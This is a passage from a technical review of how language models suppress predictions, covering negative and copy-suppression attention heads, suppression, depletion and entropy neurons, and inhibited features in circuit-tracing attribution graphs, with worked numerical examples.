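The head's output is the same in all three rows. The task matters too, because a head that lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to will push against the answer in one task and help it in another. Direct logit attribution leaves out a head's effects through later layers.

### Negative name movers

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced GPT-2 Small's answers in the name-completion task to 26 heads. To find the heads that directly affect the logits, they replaced each head's output with its output on a similar prompt containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through other heads. In the unmodified model, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's. Replacing the output of a name mover reduced this difference, while replacing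 that of L10H7 or L11H10 increased it, so they named these two "negative name mover heads".

Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending to a single name and checked whether that name was among the five tokens the head raised most. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output to test the two negative heads, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The negative heads are therefore close to copying heads with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge, which agrees with the later finding that L10H7 reduces overconfidence.

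The same circuit contains four "S-inhibition" heads, which help the model give the correct answer despite their name. They attend to the second "Mary" and write information that makes the name movers attend less to the first one. Direct logit attribution assigns the resulting effect on the answer to the name movers.

A circuit can match a model's performance without the heads that oppose the answer. The researchers compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the negative and backup heads. The simpler circuit's lead for the correct name was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was only within 0.46. But the simpler circuit no longer behaved like the model when the researchers removed further heads from both.

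### Anti-induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by their behavior, which is to continue repeated patterns. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. Anti-induction heads find the same earlier B and make the model less likely to predict it.

The standard test for anti-induction uses a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 had the strongest anti-induction effect of any head in GPT-2 Small, and the strongest suppression in the name-completion task. Copy suppression can explain both results. Once induction heads predict the token that came next the first time, L10H7 attends to that token's earlier occurrence and lowers its logit, so L10H7 doesn't need to recognize the repeated pattern. They also found agreement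 between the two tests in other models, but only among heads that suppressed in both, so it may overstate how often a head behaves the same way in different tasks.

The term "anti-induction" is not entirely standard. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses it for attention from a token to an earlier copy of the same token. The paper's anti-induction score depends only on attention weights, so a head can score highly whether it makes the model more or less likely to predict the token it attends to.

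A head's weights can indicate whether it suppresses the tokens it attends to, regardless of the task. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a test for copying heads that counts the positive real eigenvalues of $W_E W_{OV} W_U$, the matrix that maps each attended token to changes in the logits. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. A head that suppresses what it attends to should have mostly negative eigenvalues.

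### Copying develops before suppression

McDougall and colleagues had suggested using checkpoints saved during training to see whether negative heads form when copying does. *Copying Before Suppression* traced a related sequence in three Pythia models on the name-completion task. All three models went through an early period in which they preferred the repeated name, so their accuracy in a choice between the two names fell below the 50% expected from guessing:

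| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Training step at the lowest point | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Heads selected as harmful | 21 of 144 | 17 of 384 | 22 of 128 |
| Change in the correct name's lead after replacing their outputs | +0.80 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Later suppressing head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Its attention to the second "Mary" at the lowest point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
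| Its attention to the second "Mary" after training | 93% | 34% | 53% |

The 160M model's loss on ordinary text kept falling during this period. The drop in accuracy is also limited in scope, because when accuracy was lowest, the model's most likely next token was neither name on almost 99% of prompts. But the preference for the repeated name appeared in all nine additional training runs that the researchers examined.

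To find the harmful heads, they replaced the output of each head, one at a time, at the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy. They kept the heads whose replacement made the correct name more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the repeated name and an unrelated third name. Without changing this selection, they then measured its effect on prompts with new names and sentence templates. In a separate test on the 160M model, the selected set changed the correct name's lead by 1.09, compared with at most 0.06 for 200 other sets of heads with similar attention and output.

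This selection shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy. To test for copying, the researchers changed only the information the heads read at the first "Mary", substituting another name. In the 160M model, this lowered the logit of "Mary" by 2.0 and raised the logit of the substituted name by 2.3, so the heads do copy the name they read.

The researchers chose the suppressing head at the end of training, picking the single head whose replacement reduced the correct name's lead the most. A head that raises the correct name's logit could also have met this criterion. The researchers checked only afterwards that the chosen heads attend to the repeated name and lower its logit.

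Selecting heads by their effect creates two problems. The largest of many measured effects is likely to be an overestimate, so the measurement used to select a head isn't independent evidence of the head's importance. A head chosen for its strong effect at the end of training will also tend to have a weaker effect at earlier checkpoints, so some of the increase in the table would appear even if suppression had been present throughout training and had only moved between heads.

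The researchers got better evidence by copying the suppressing head's final weights into the early model and leaving everything else unchanged. This closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap between the early and final leads in the three models, and raised accuracy to between 69% and 89%. The early models could evidently use the suppression but hadn't learned it yet. This still doesn't explain why copying develops first.

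L8H9 lowers the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and so increases the correct name's lead. It would therefore not count as a negative head in this task. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small also lowers the name it attends to, but that name is the correct one. The label can change during training, as in the 160M model, where the heads that had harmed the answer at the lowest point later began to help it.

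### Negation: less support for the old answer

A model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" should name a city other than Madrid. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on negated versions of questions the models had answered correctly. The models repeated their original answer 37% to 71% of the time, and more often when they had been more confident in it.

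The researchers then looked for the heads responsible when Gemma 3 12B successfully changed its answer. They ranked heads by how much the negation changed each head's attention from the final token, and tested the top five on separate prompts. Because they didn't select heads by their effect on the answer, the measured effects are less likely to be inflated than if they had searched for the largest effect.

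One of the five heads, L31H13, normally attends to words such as "Spain" and supports the original answer. Negation reduced its attention to these words from 36.3% to 8.6%. Restoring the information the head normally takes from them raised the log probability of the original answer by 0.129 nats (making it about 14% more likely) and lowered that of the new answer by 0.028 nats.

This effect is small and differs from that of L10H7, which writes against a token, because L31H13 mostly stops promoting one. Under negation, L31H13 lowers "Madrid" relative to its output on the original question, but it may still raise the token relative to an output of zero.

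Restoring the complete outputs of all five heads had a much larger effect. The researchers measured how far this moved the gap between the two answers' log probabilities back toward its value on the original question, where 100% would be a complete return:

| Model | Five selected heads | Five random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.5% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.4% | 2.1% |

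After subtracting the effect of random heads, the selected heads account for 17.5 percentage points in the 4B model and 19.3 in the 12B model. The effect is larger in the 4B model before this subtraction because random heads also matter more there.

A head can suppress the old answer without promoting the new one. In one example, where the original answer was "Red" and the new one was "Blue", the change in L31H13's output lowered "Red" but raised words related to black. Other heads seem to promote the whole category of possible answers, and certain MLP neurons favor particular members of it.

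This division isn't exact. Removing L25H8's output raised the original answer by 1.468 nats and lowered the new one by 0.489. We might have expected the head to affect "Madrid" and other cities equally, because it supports answers of the right category both with and without the negation. Yoon and colleagues measured the effect after the change had passed through all later layers, so L25H8 could be lowering the original answer indirectly, through other components.

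When the model wrongly repeated its answer, L31H13's attention to words like "Spain" still fell, but only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Removing everything the selected heads took from those words changed just 5% of the wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the mechanism is active in these cases but too weak. The experiment suggests that strengthening these heads' suppression would rarely correct the answer by itself.

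### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

If a prompt contains a false statement, a model can repeat the statement or give the answer it learned in training. A typical test prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and then asks the model to complete the same sentence. L10H7 and L11H10, which look harmful in the name-completion task, look helpful here because they favor "English".

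*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement among researchers about why. One group called such heads factual recall heads and suggested that they suppress the copying of false words. The alternative is that they suppress copying in general, which helps in these tests only because the word available for copying is always false.

The 2025 study first repeated an earlier experiment that multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by a factor $\alpha$. GPT-2 answered 412 of 10,000 prompts correctly with normal attention and 5,274 with $\alpha = 10$. Strengthening random heads from the same layers by factors of up to 10 mostly left the false answer in place.

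The researchers then replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one. A head that suppresses only falsehoods should now have no effect, but the proportion of correct answers fell steadily as $\alpha$ increased, to below 70% at $\alpha = 10$. Strengthening the corresponding heads in Pythia-6.9B also reduced correct answers to below 70%. The heads suppress a true word too, which supports the second explanation.

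Another comparison suggests that GPT-2's heads don't recall facts either. In 62% of its prompts, the subject of the sentence contained the correct answer. With $\alpha = 10$, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly but only 23% of the others. On those others, it gave neither the true nor the false word 45% of the time. Suppressing the false word seems to leave the model with its next-best guess, which is often another word it can copy.

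Multiplying attention by ten puts a model in a state it would never reach normally, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the heads' ordinary role. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because the decline with true statements began at lower values of $\alpha$ and fits what L10H7 does on web text. The experiment can't rule out that the heads suppress falsehoods slightly more, but they clearly don't need a falsehood to suppress.

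Campregher and colleagues also found heads whose effect changes sign with the subject matter. In Pythia-6.9B, L24H5 favors the false word when the answer is a place and the true one when it is a language. Its effect averages only 0.03 over the whole dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts, so a search based on averages would miss it. The most influential heads in GPT-2 varied in strength but not in sign. Heads may specialize more in larger models, but two models from different families aren't enough to establish this.

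### Forbidden answers in Llama 2

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied suppression in response to an explicit instruction. They told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete a factual sentence truthfully without using a particular word. Forbidding the correct answer, such as "California" for the location of the Golden Gate Bridge, reduced its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong answer.

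The researchers divided the model into 1,057 components: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP layers and the initial embedding. For each one, they took its output from a prompt that forbade the correct answer and inserted it into a prompt that forbade a wrong one. The 35 most important components, 28 of them heads, together reproduced the full suppression. Some of the others counteracted the suppression, so the full effect is the net result of all 1,057.

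The top ten heads put an average of 19.6% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.9% for the remaining heads, and most tended to suppress the tokens they attended to. But the heads didn't all work the same way. The most important head, L18H9, put 57% of its attention on the forbidden word. L31H27, also among the 35, put only 0.04% there, so it must have contributed in some other way. A head outside the group put more attention on the forbidden word than L31H27 did and had a more suppressive output.

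Several heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was also the answer the model was already predicting, which resembles copy suppression. The instruction to avoid a word worked partly through these heads, but they could also suppress a word that wasn't forbidden. When the forbidden word was "floor", which was irrelevant to the question, the model's probability of answering "California" was 96.3%. Describing the assistant as "from California" lowered this to 17.7%, because the suppressing heads attended to the harmless mention of the state. Restoring the most important suppressing head's output from before the description was added raised the probability to 37.3%.

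### A head that avoids its own token

Head L1H5 in GPT-2 Small is negative in a different sense. It attends to tokens from the same category as the current one, for example from "cat" to "dog" or from "red" to "blue", but not to the current token itself or to earlier copies of it. If the text contains no other member of the category, the head attends to the first position.

The explanation lies in the query-key matrix $W_{QK}$. We can split it into a symmetric part, which gives the same score when the query and key change places, and an antisymmetric part, which contributes nothing when a vector is matched with itself. If the symmetric part has eigenvectors $p_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the score of a token's vector $x$ with itself is

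$$x^\top W_{QK}\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i (p_i \cdot x)^2$$

The squares can't be negative, so only negative eigenvalues can lower this score. Suppose there are two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and -2, and that along them "cat" has coordinates (2, 1) and "dog" has coordinates (2, -1). The first coordinate represents the category they share, and the second distinguishes them:

- "cat" with "cat": $1 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 - 2 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 2$
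- "cat" with "dog": $1 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 - 2 \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) = 6$

The head would attend more to "dog" than to "cat". This depends on the tokens' identities rather than their positions, since removing the position information had almost no effect on the head's behavior. The head therefore avoids earlier copies of a token as well as the token's own position.

An analysis of L1H5 found that 33 of 64 eigenvalues were negative, about the same share as in a random symmetric matrix. The stronger evidence is that setting the negative eigenvalues to zero, or reversing their sign, made tokens attend more to themselves while mostly preserving the categories.

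Whether L1H5 raises or lowers any logit depends on its output-value matrix, not on any of this. Negative eigenvalues in the matrix from attended tokens to logits indicate suppression of a prediction, but the negative eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ do not.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of the detailed evidence for heads that write against an answer comes from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. The negation study provides some evidence for models released in 2025 and 2026, but that evidence is strongest for Gemma 3.

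Yoon and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, and Qwen3.5 9B. They subtracted the average change that negation makes to the residual stream at the final token, which sometimes brought back the original answer. They then returned selected heads and neurons to the values they had under negation, and compared the result with random components:

| Model | Original answer after subtraction | After restoring selected components | Difference from random components |
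|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.4% | 34.3% | -12.3 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.6% | 17.4% | -39.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 13.6% | -7.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 11.1% | 2.6% | -7.7 points |

The selected components helped suppress the original answer in all four models. In Llama and Qwen, the subtraction rarely brought the answer back, so there was less for the components to suppress. The experiment restored heads and neurons together, so it doesn't show how much the heads contributed.

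The study could measure only the behavior of proprietary models, because outside researchers can't inspect their attention heads. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer under negation in 52% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40%.

It is still unknown whether current models contain individual heads as specialized as L10H7. Copy suppression was weaker per head in Llama 2 than in GPT-2 Small, and newer designs make such heads harder to look for. Qwen3.5, for example, combines ordinary attention with linear attention, which stores information in a running memory without producing the usual attention weights over earlier tokens. Researchers can still measure what the linear attention layers add to each logit, but they can't identify a suppressing head there just by checking which token it attends to.

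## Neurons that lower the probability of tokens

An attention head like L10H7 can only suppress tokens that appear in the context, but an MLP neuron can lower the logits of some tokens in any text if its output vector points away from their unembedding directions.

### Reading the effect from the weights

Let $w_{\text{out}}$ be a neuron's output vector and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. If the neuron's activation is $a$ and we hold the LayerNorm scale fixed at $s$, the neuron changes the logits by

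$$\Delta z = \frac{a}{s}\, W_U w_{\text{out}}$$

The vector $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's projection onto the vocabulary. It has one entry per token and is the same on every input. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used the distribution of these entries to sort neurons into types. Three made-up projections show how:

| Type | Effect on the vocabulary | Variance | Skew | Excess kurtosis |
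|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises 1% of tokens by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 95 |
| Suppression | Lowers 1% of tokens by 1 | 0.01 | -9.8 | 95 |
| Partition | Raises half by 1, lowers half by 1 | 1 | 0 | -2 |

High kurtosis means the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest, and the sign of the skew indicates whether it raises or lowers the probability of those few. In GPT-2 Medium, one prediction neuron raises the probability of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the probability of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the probability of tokens that begin with a space and lowers that of tokens that don't, which shifts the prediction toward starting a new word instead of continuing the current one.

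These statistics also avoid the ambiguity of softmax, because adding a constant to every entry doesn't change them. A neuron that lowered the logits of 99% of the vocabulary equally would have positive skew and count as a prediction neuron, which is correct because it would make the remaining 1% more likely.

High kurtosis is a reasonable sign that a neuron handles a single concept. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. But a neuron that slightly lowers the probability of several unrelated groups of tokens may have low kurtosis, in which case a count of suppression neurons based on kurtosis would leave it out.

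### Suppression at high activation

In a model with GELU, a suppression neuron has a negative output weight for the tokens it suppresses, so it lowers their probability most when it is most active. Its strongest suppression therefore occurs on the inputs that maximize its activation, not on those that minimize it.

A suppression neuron's top-activating inputs show when it is active but not which tokens it lowers, and they can suggest the opposite of its function. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons activate far more often when the actual next token is one of those they lower. The top examples for a neuron that suppresses years would probably include many passages where the next token is a year, such as "1970", and a researcher could easily conclude that the neuron predicts years. GPT-2 Medium also has neurons that do predict years, and the output weights would distinguish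 the two kinds even if their top examples looked alike.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons activate when a token from their set is plausible but not certain. Many prediction and suppression neurons affect the same set of tokens, so the model may be combining several imperfect estimates into a better one. A simpler rule would also explain the pattern: each suppression neuron partly opposes what earlier layers predict.

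### Why the final layers contain so many

Gurnee and colleagues measured the projections of all neurons in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the model onward, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models showed much the same pattern. Unlike GPT-2, Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so a shared matrix can't be the cause of the pattern.

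*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the count to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. The number of prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. Phi models had by far the most of both, with prediction neurons making up as much as about 15% of a layer and suppression neurons as much as about 25%.

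Some newer models run one block of layers several times. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that each pass through the block often goes through stages similar to those of a whole ordinary model, so a final stage can occur more than once. In Ouro, which has no final layers after the block, logit-lens predictions improve toward the end of each loop, and the early layers of the next loop partly undo the improvement. A neuron's projection onto the unembedding is harder to interpret in such a block because, except in the last loop, the neuron's output passes through the block again before it reaches the unembedding.

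A count of neurons doesn't measure their effects. A layer with more suppression neurons than prediction neurons could still raise more logits than it lowers if its prediction neurons are active more often or have larger output weights.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark propose that late suppression neurons delete features the model no longer needs, lower the probability of tokens that can't come next, or correct the model's confidence. They have some indirect evidence for the confidence correction. When they used the logit lens to read predictions after each layer, entropy sometimes rose in the final layers of Pythia models, which would fit neurons that reduce overconfidence. But attention heads and other neurons in those layers could also cause the rise. The researchers also suggest that suppression neurons can make a prediction either more or less certain, so entropy alone can't test their account,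 because both a rise and a fall would fit it.

Removing or moving whole layers doesn't isolate the neurons either. Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of the Pythia models but largely preserved those of GPT-2, although suppression neurons are common in the final layers of both.

The researchers also tested whether groups of neurons contain more information than single ones. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token would be "ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which fits the finding that they activate when their tokens are likely. Groups did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. However, a linear classifier usually improves with more inputs, and this one made only a yes-or-no prediction, while the model had to choose from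 its whole vocabulary. The experiment shows that the neurons carry information about "ing", but not that the model combines them in this way.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tested the causal effect of neurons that recur across separately trained models by setting their outputs to zero. Predictions changed most when those neurons were in the first layer. The study didn't test suppression neurons separately. Replacing only the late suppression neurons' outputs with their averages would show whether the tokens they suppress become too likely, and whether the model becomes overconfident.

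### Neurons that write against the current token

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found another kind of suppression in the first half of the OPT models, which use ReLU. They searched for token-detecting neurons, which respond to a few particular tokens regardless of the earlier context. To qualify, a neuron had to activate at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 such neurons. Most of them detect variants of one word:

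| Layer | Detects | Among the tokens it raises most | Among the tokens it lowers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "title", "titles" | "holder", "holders" | "title", "titles" |
| 5 | "weather", "Weather" | "patterns", "conditions" | "weather", "Weather" |
| 10 | "school", "schools" | "girl", "boy", "district" | "school", "schools" |

The neuron raises the probability of plausible next words, such as "patterns" after "weather", and lowers the probability of the tokens that activated it. Over 80% of the token-detecting neurons lower the probability of the tokens they detect, compared with the roughly half expected if their output vectors pointed in random directions. The detected tokens aren't always the ones these neurons lower most.

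Voita and colleagues interpret this as deletion of the current token. At the word "school", the residual stream starts as the embedding of "school" and has to end as a prediction of the next word, so the model no longer needs the current word's identity. But OPT uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a vector that deletes "school" also makes the model less likely to predict "school" again. We can't determine from the weights which of these effects training selected for. In either case, these neurons respond to the current token, unlike copy suppression, which responds to a predicted one.

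### Six input-output classes

In a gated neuron, the output weights alone don't show whether the neuron raises or lowers a token, because the activation can have either sign. Gerstner and Schütze therefore compare what a neuron reads with what it writes. They measure the cosine between the output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ and each of the two input vectors, $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{gate}}$, and count a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size is above 0.5. For the gate, only the size of the cosine matters, because its sign is as much a convention as the sign of the activation. This gives six classes:

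| Class | $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$ | Size of $\cos(w_{\text{gate}}, w_{\text{out}})$ | Share of neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Positive | Large | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Positive | Near zero | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Negative | Large | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Negative | Near zero | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Near zero | Large | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Near zero | 54.6% |

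Enrichment neurons add more of a direction they detect, and depletion neurons remove some of it. A proportional change neuron writes along the direction its gate reads, and something else determines the amount and sign. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction it doesn't read.

To see how depletion works, let $r$ be a direction of length one that represents the prediction "review", and suppose the residual stream's projection onto it is 2. An idealized depletion neuron has $w_{\text{gate}} = w_{\text{in}} = r$ and $w_{\text{out}} = -0.4r$. Leaving out normalization:

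1. The gate value is 2, and SiLU turns it into 1.76.
2. The linear input is also 2, so the activation is $1.76 \cdot 2 = 3.52$.
3. The neuron adds $3.52 \cdot (-0.4r) = -1.41r$ to the stream.
4. The projection onto $r$ falls from 2 to 0.59.

In a conditional depletion neuron, the gate reads something else, such as whether a verb should come next. If the gate value is 2, the neuron reduces a projection of 2 to 0.59, as before, but it also moves a projection of -2 to -0.59, so it shrinks the projection regardless of sign. A slightly negative gate value makes the projection grow instead. At a gate value of -1.28, a projection of 2 would grow to 2.22.

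Depletion can raise a token's logit. One conditional depletion neuron in OLMo-7B activates when the residual stream points away from "these" and toward words like "today" and "nowadays". It then promotes "these", which makes sense where "these days" would fit.

In all 12 gated models, the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers. Depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few layers. Conditional depletion neurons, when a model has them, appear somewhat earlier. OLMo-1B has the highest share of conditional depletion neurons, which make up 17% of one middle layer. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, which aren't gated, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights mainly in the first quarter of the layers. Findings about where older models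 delete information may therefore not apply to newer ones.

Depletion and suppression neurons both become more common near the end of the network, but in OLMo-7B they barely overlap. Only one of 410 suppression neurons belongs to either depletion class. Of the 847 depletion neurons, 187 count as prediction neurons and none as suppression neurons. Suppression depends only on which tokens a neuron makes less likely, while depletion depends on whether the neuron writes against what it reads.

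The near-total separation is less certain, however. To label a gated neuron as predicting or suppressing, Gerstner and Schütze had to guess the usual sign of its activation from the angle between its input vectors, and they call this guess not very trustworthy. For example, the neuron that writes against "again" has input vectors that point in nearly opposite directions. This suggests negative activations, which would make it a prediction neuron, but it often activates positively and then lowers the probability of "again". Counting the signs of activations on real text would give more reliable labels.

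Gerstner and Schütze suggest that depletion neurons remove information that the model doesn't need for the next token. They plan to test this with ablations, but so far the evidence comes from weights and a few examples.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer reduce the model's confidence without favoring any token. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in GPT-2 Medium whose weights were among the largest in the model, but whose projection onto the vocabulary had the lowest variance of any neuron. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron with no function shouldn't have kept them.

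Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how these entropy neurons work. Of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, about a dozen have almost no effect on the logits. An entropy neuron writes a large vector $v$ into those dimensions, so $W_U v \approx 0$. But the vector makes the stream longer, and LayerNorm then divides by a larger scale $s'$ instead of $s$:

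$$z' = \frac{W_U (x + v)}{s'} \approx \frac{s}{s'}\, z$$

All the logits shrink by the same factor. If the scale doubles, logits of 3, 2 and 1 become 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The first token loses probability but remains the most likely. A suppression neuron that lowered only that token's logit could have put another token ahead.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with LayerNorm's scale free to change and once with the scale fixed. For 100 random neurons, the loss changed about equally in both versions. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect, and sometimes most of it. Direct logit attribution also holds the scale fixed, so someone relying on it would wrongly conclude that these neurons barely matter. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy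 neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 and Gemma.

Entropy neurons seem to limit the model's confidence in its predictions. The strongest one in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. When a sequence of 100 tokens appeared twice, this neuron was more active the second time, when the model was very confident. Limiting its activation to its average from the first occurrence reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Disabling an induction head, which helps the model continue repeated text, also made the neuron less active.

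*INTRYGUE* (2026) found a similar connection when models answer questions from documents in the prompt. Ablating the top 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) reports that entropy neurons also suppress copying from the context when the context conflicts with what the model learned in training. This is harder to explain by rescaling alone, because rescaling can't change which token ranks first. Either the neurons also affect the ranking directly, or the model picks different words when it samples at random from a flatter distribution.

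An entropy neuron's effect can also reverse. In the layer before GPT-2 Medium's entropy neuron, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with a nearly opposite output vector (cosine -0.89). Raising its activation lowered the entropy. They also found that raising the entropy neuron's own activation sometimes lowered the entropy. This is likely because the length of the stream depends on the square of its component along $v$. If that component is negative, adding $v$ first brings it closer to zero and shortens the stream.

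Token frequency neurons are intermediate between neurons that suppress particular tokens and neurons that rescale all the logits. They change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found one in Pythia 410M that lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Surprisingly, this brings the predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, which suggests that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

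## Features held silent by other features

Suppression neurons lower the logits of tokens, but features can also suppress other features earlier in the computation. A feature held at zero this way adds nothing to the output, and its absence can change the answer. For example, a model may give a date it doesn't know because other features kept its "can't answer" features from activating.

### How an attribution graph is built

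*Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder to trace how features affect one another. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce what the MLP layers add to the residual stream rather than to reconstruct the stream. Each feature uses an input vector to read from the stream at one layer, and has output vectors for the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

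The nodes of the graph are the features that are active on one prompt, together with the token embeddings, the output logits and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. In the simplest case, where a source feature $s$ has a single output vector $d_s$ and a target feature $t$ has the input vector $e_t$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

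where $a_s$ is the source's activation. Since $a_s$ is never negative, a negative edge means that the source's output vector points away from what the target reads. In a real model, the source's output can also reach the target through attention heads, so the full weight is a sum over all such routes. The method fixes the attention weights and normalization scales at their values on the prompt, which makes every route linear. The target's pre-activation is then the sum of its incoming edges:

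$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

These equations describe the transcoder, which may compute its outputs differently from the original model. Researchers therefore check a graph by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions.

### Why silent features are missing

The transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku have as many as 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at each token. The graph leaves out the inactive features because they have no outgoing edges.

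An inactive feature can still have large incoming edges. If several features strongly excite a target and another inhibits it by slightly more than their total, the target is inactive, and the graph omits both the target and its inputs from these features. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that its graphs by default can't explain why a feature failed to activate. Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they already suspect it matters, but they then lose one of the method's main benefits, that it needs no hypothesis in advance.

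The paper recommends comparing pairs of prompts and looking at features that are active on at least one of them, and suggests also searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from activating. The weights between features are the same on every prompt, so they can be inspected even when the target feature is silent, but many of them reflect interference from superposition. A natural way to filter them is to keep only pairs of features that are active together, which would discard the pairs in which one feature always prevents the other from activating.

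*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that process images and text, still uses only active features as nodes.

### Measuring suppression

To find out whether a silent feature is suppressed, we can split its incoming edges into total excitation $E^+$ and total inhibition $E^-$, as with maximally tense images, so that $h_t = E^+ - E^-$. If the feature activates above a threshold $\theta$, it is suppressed when

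$$E^+ > \theta \ge E^+ - E^-$$

The positive edges alone would activate it, but the negative edges prevent this.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and three source features. One detects that the text is a conversation with an assistant (weight 0.5), one detects an unfamiliar name (weight 1), and one detects a known person (weight -1). The first three columns of numbers give the edges, which are activation times weight:

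| Text | Assistant | Unfamiliar name | Known person | $E^+$ | $E^-$ | $h_t$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an unknown person | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Question about a famous person | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 0 | 3 × (-1) = -3 | 2 | 3 | -1 | 0 |
| Article about a famous person | 0 | 0 | 1 × (-1) = -1 | 0 | 1 | -1 | 0 |

The target feature is silent on both texts about a famous person, but the known-person feature suppresses it only on the question. If we remove the known-person feature, $h_t$ rises to 2 on the question, which activates the target, but only to 0 on the article, which leaves it silent.

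The residual stream already contains the output of the known-person feature, so projecting the stream onto $e_t$ gives $h_t$, which is -1 for both texts. This projection doesn't measure how strongly an input drives the feature, because the inhibition has already been subtracted. Subtracting it again would give -4 for the question instead of -1.

Direct edges can also understate an inhibitor's effect. If the known-person feature also suppresses the unfamiliar-name feature, removing the first could bring the second back to 2 and raise $h_t$ on the question to 4.

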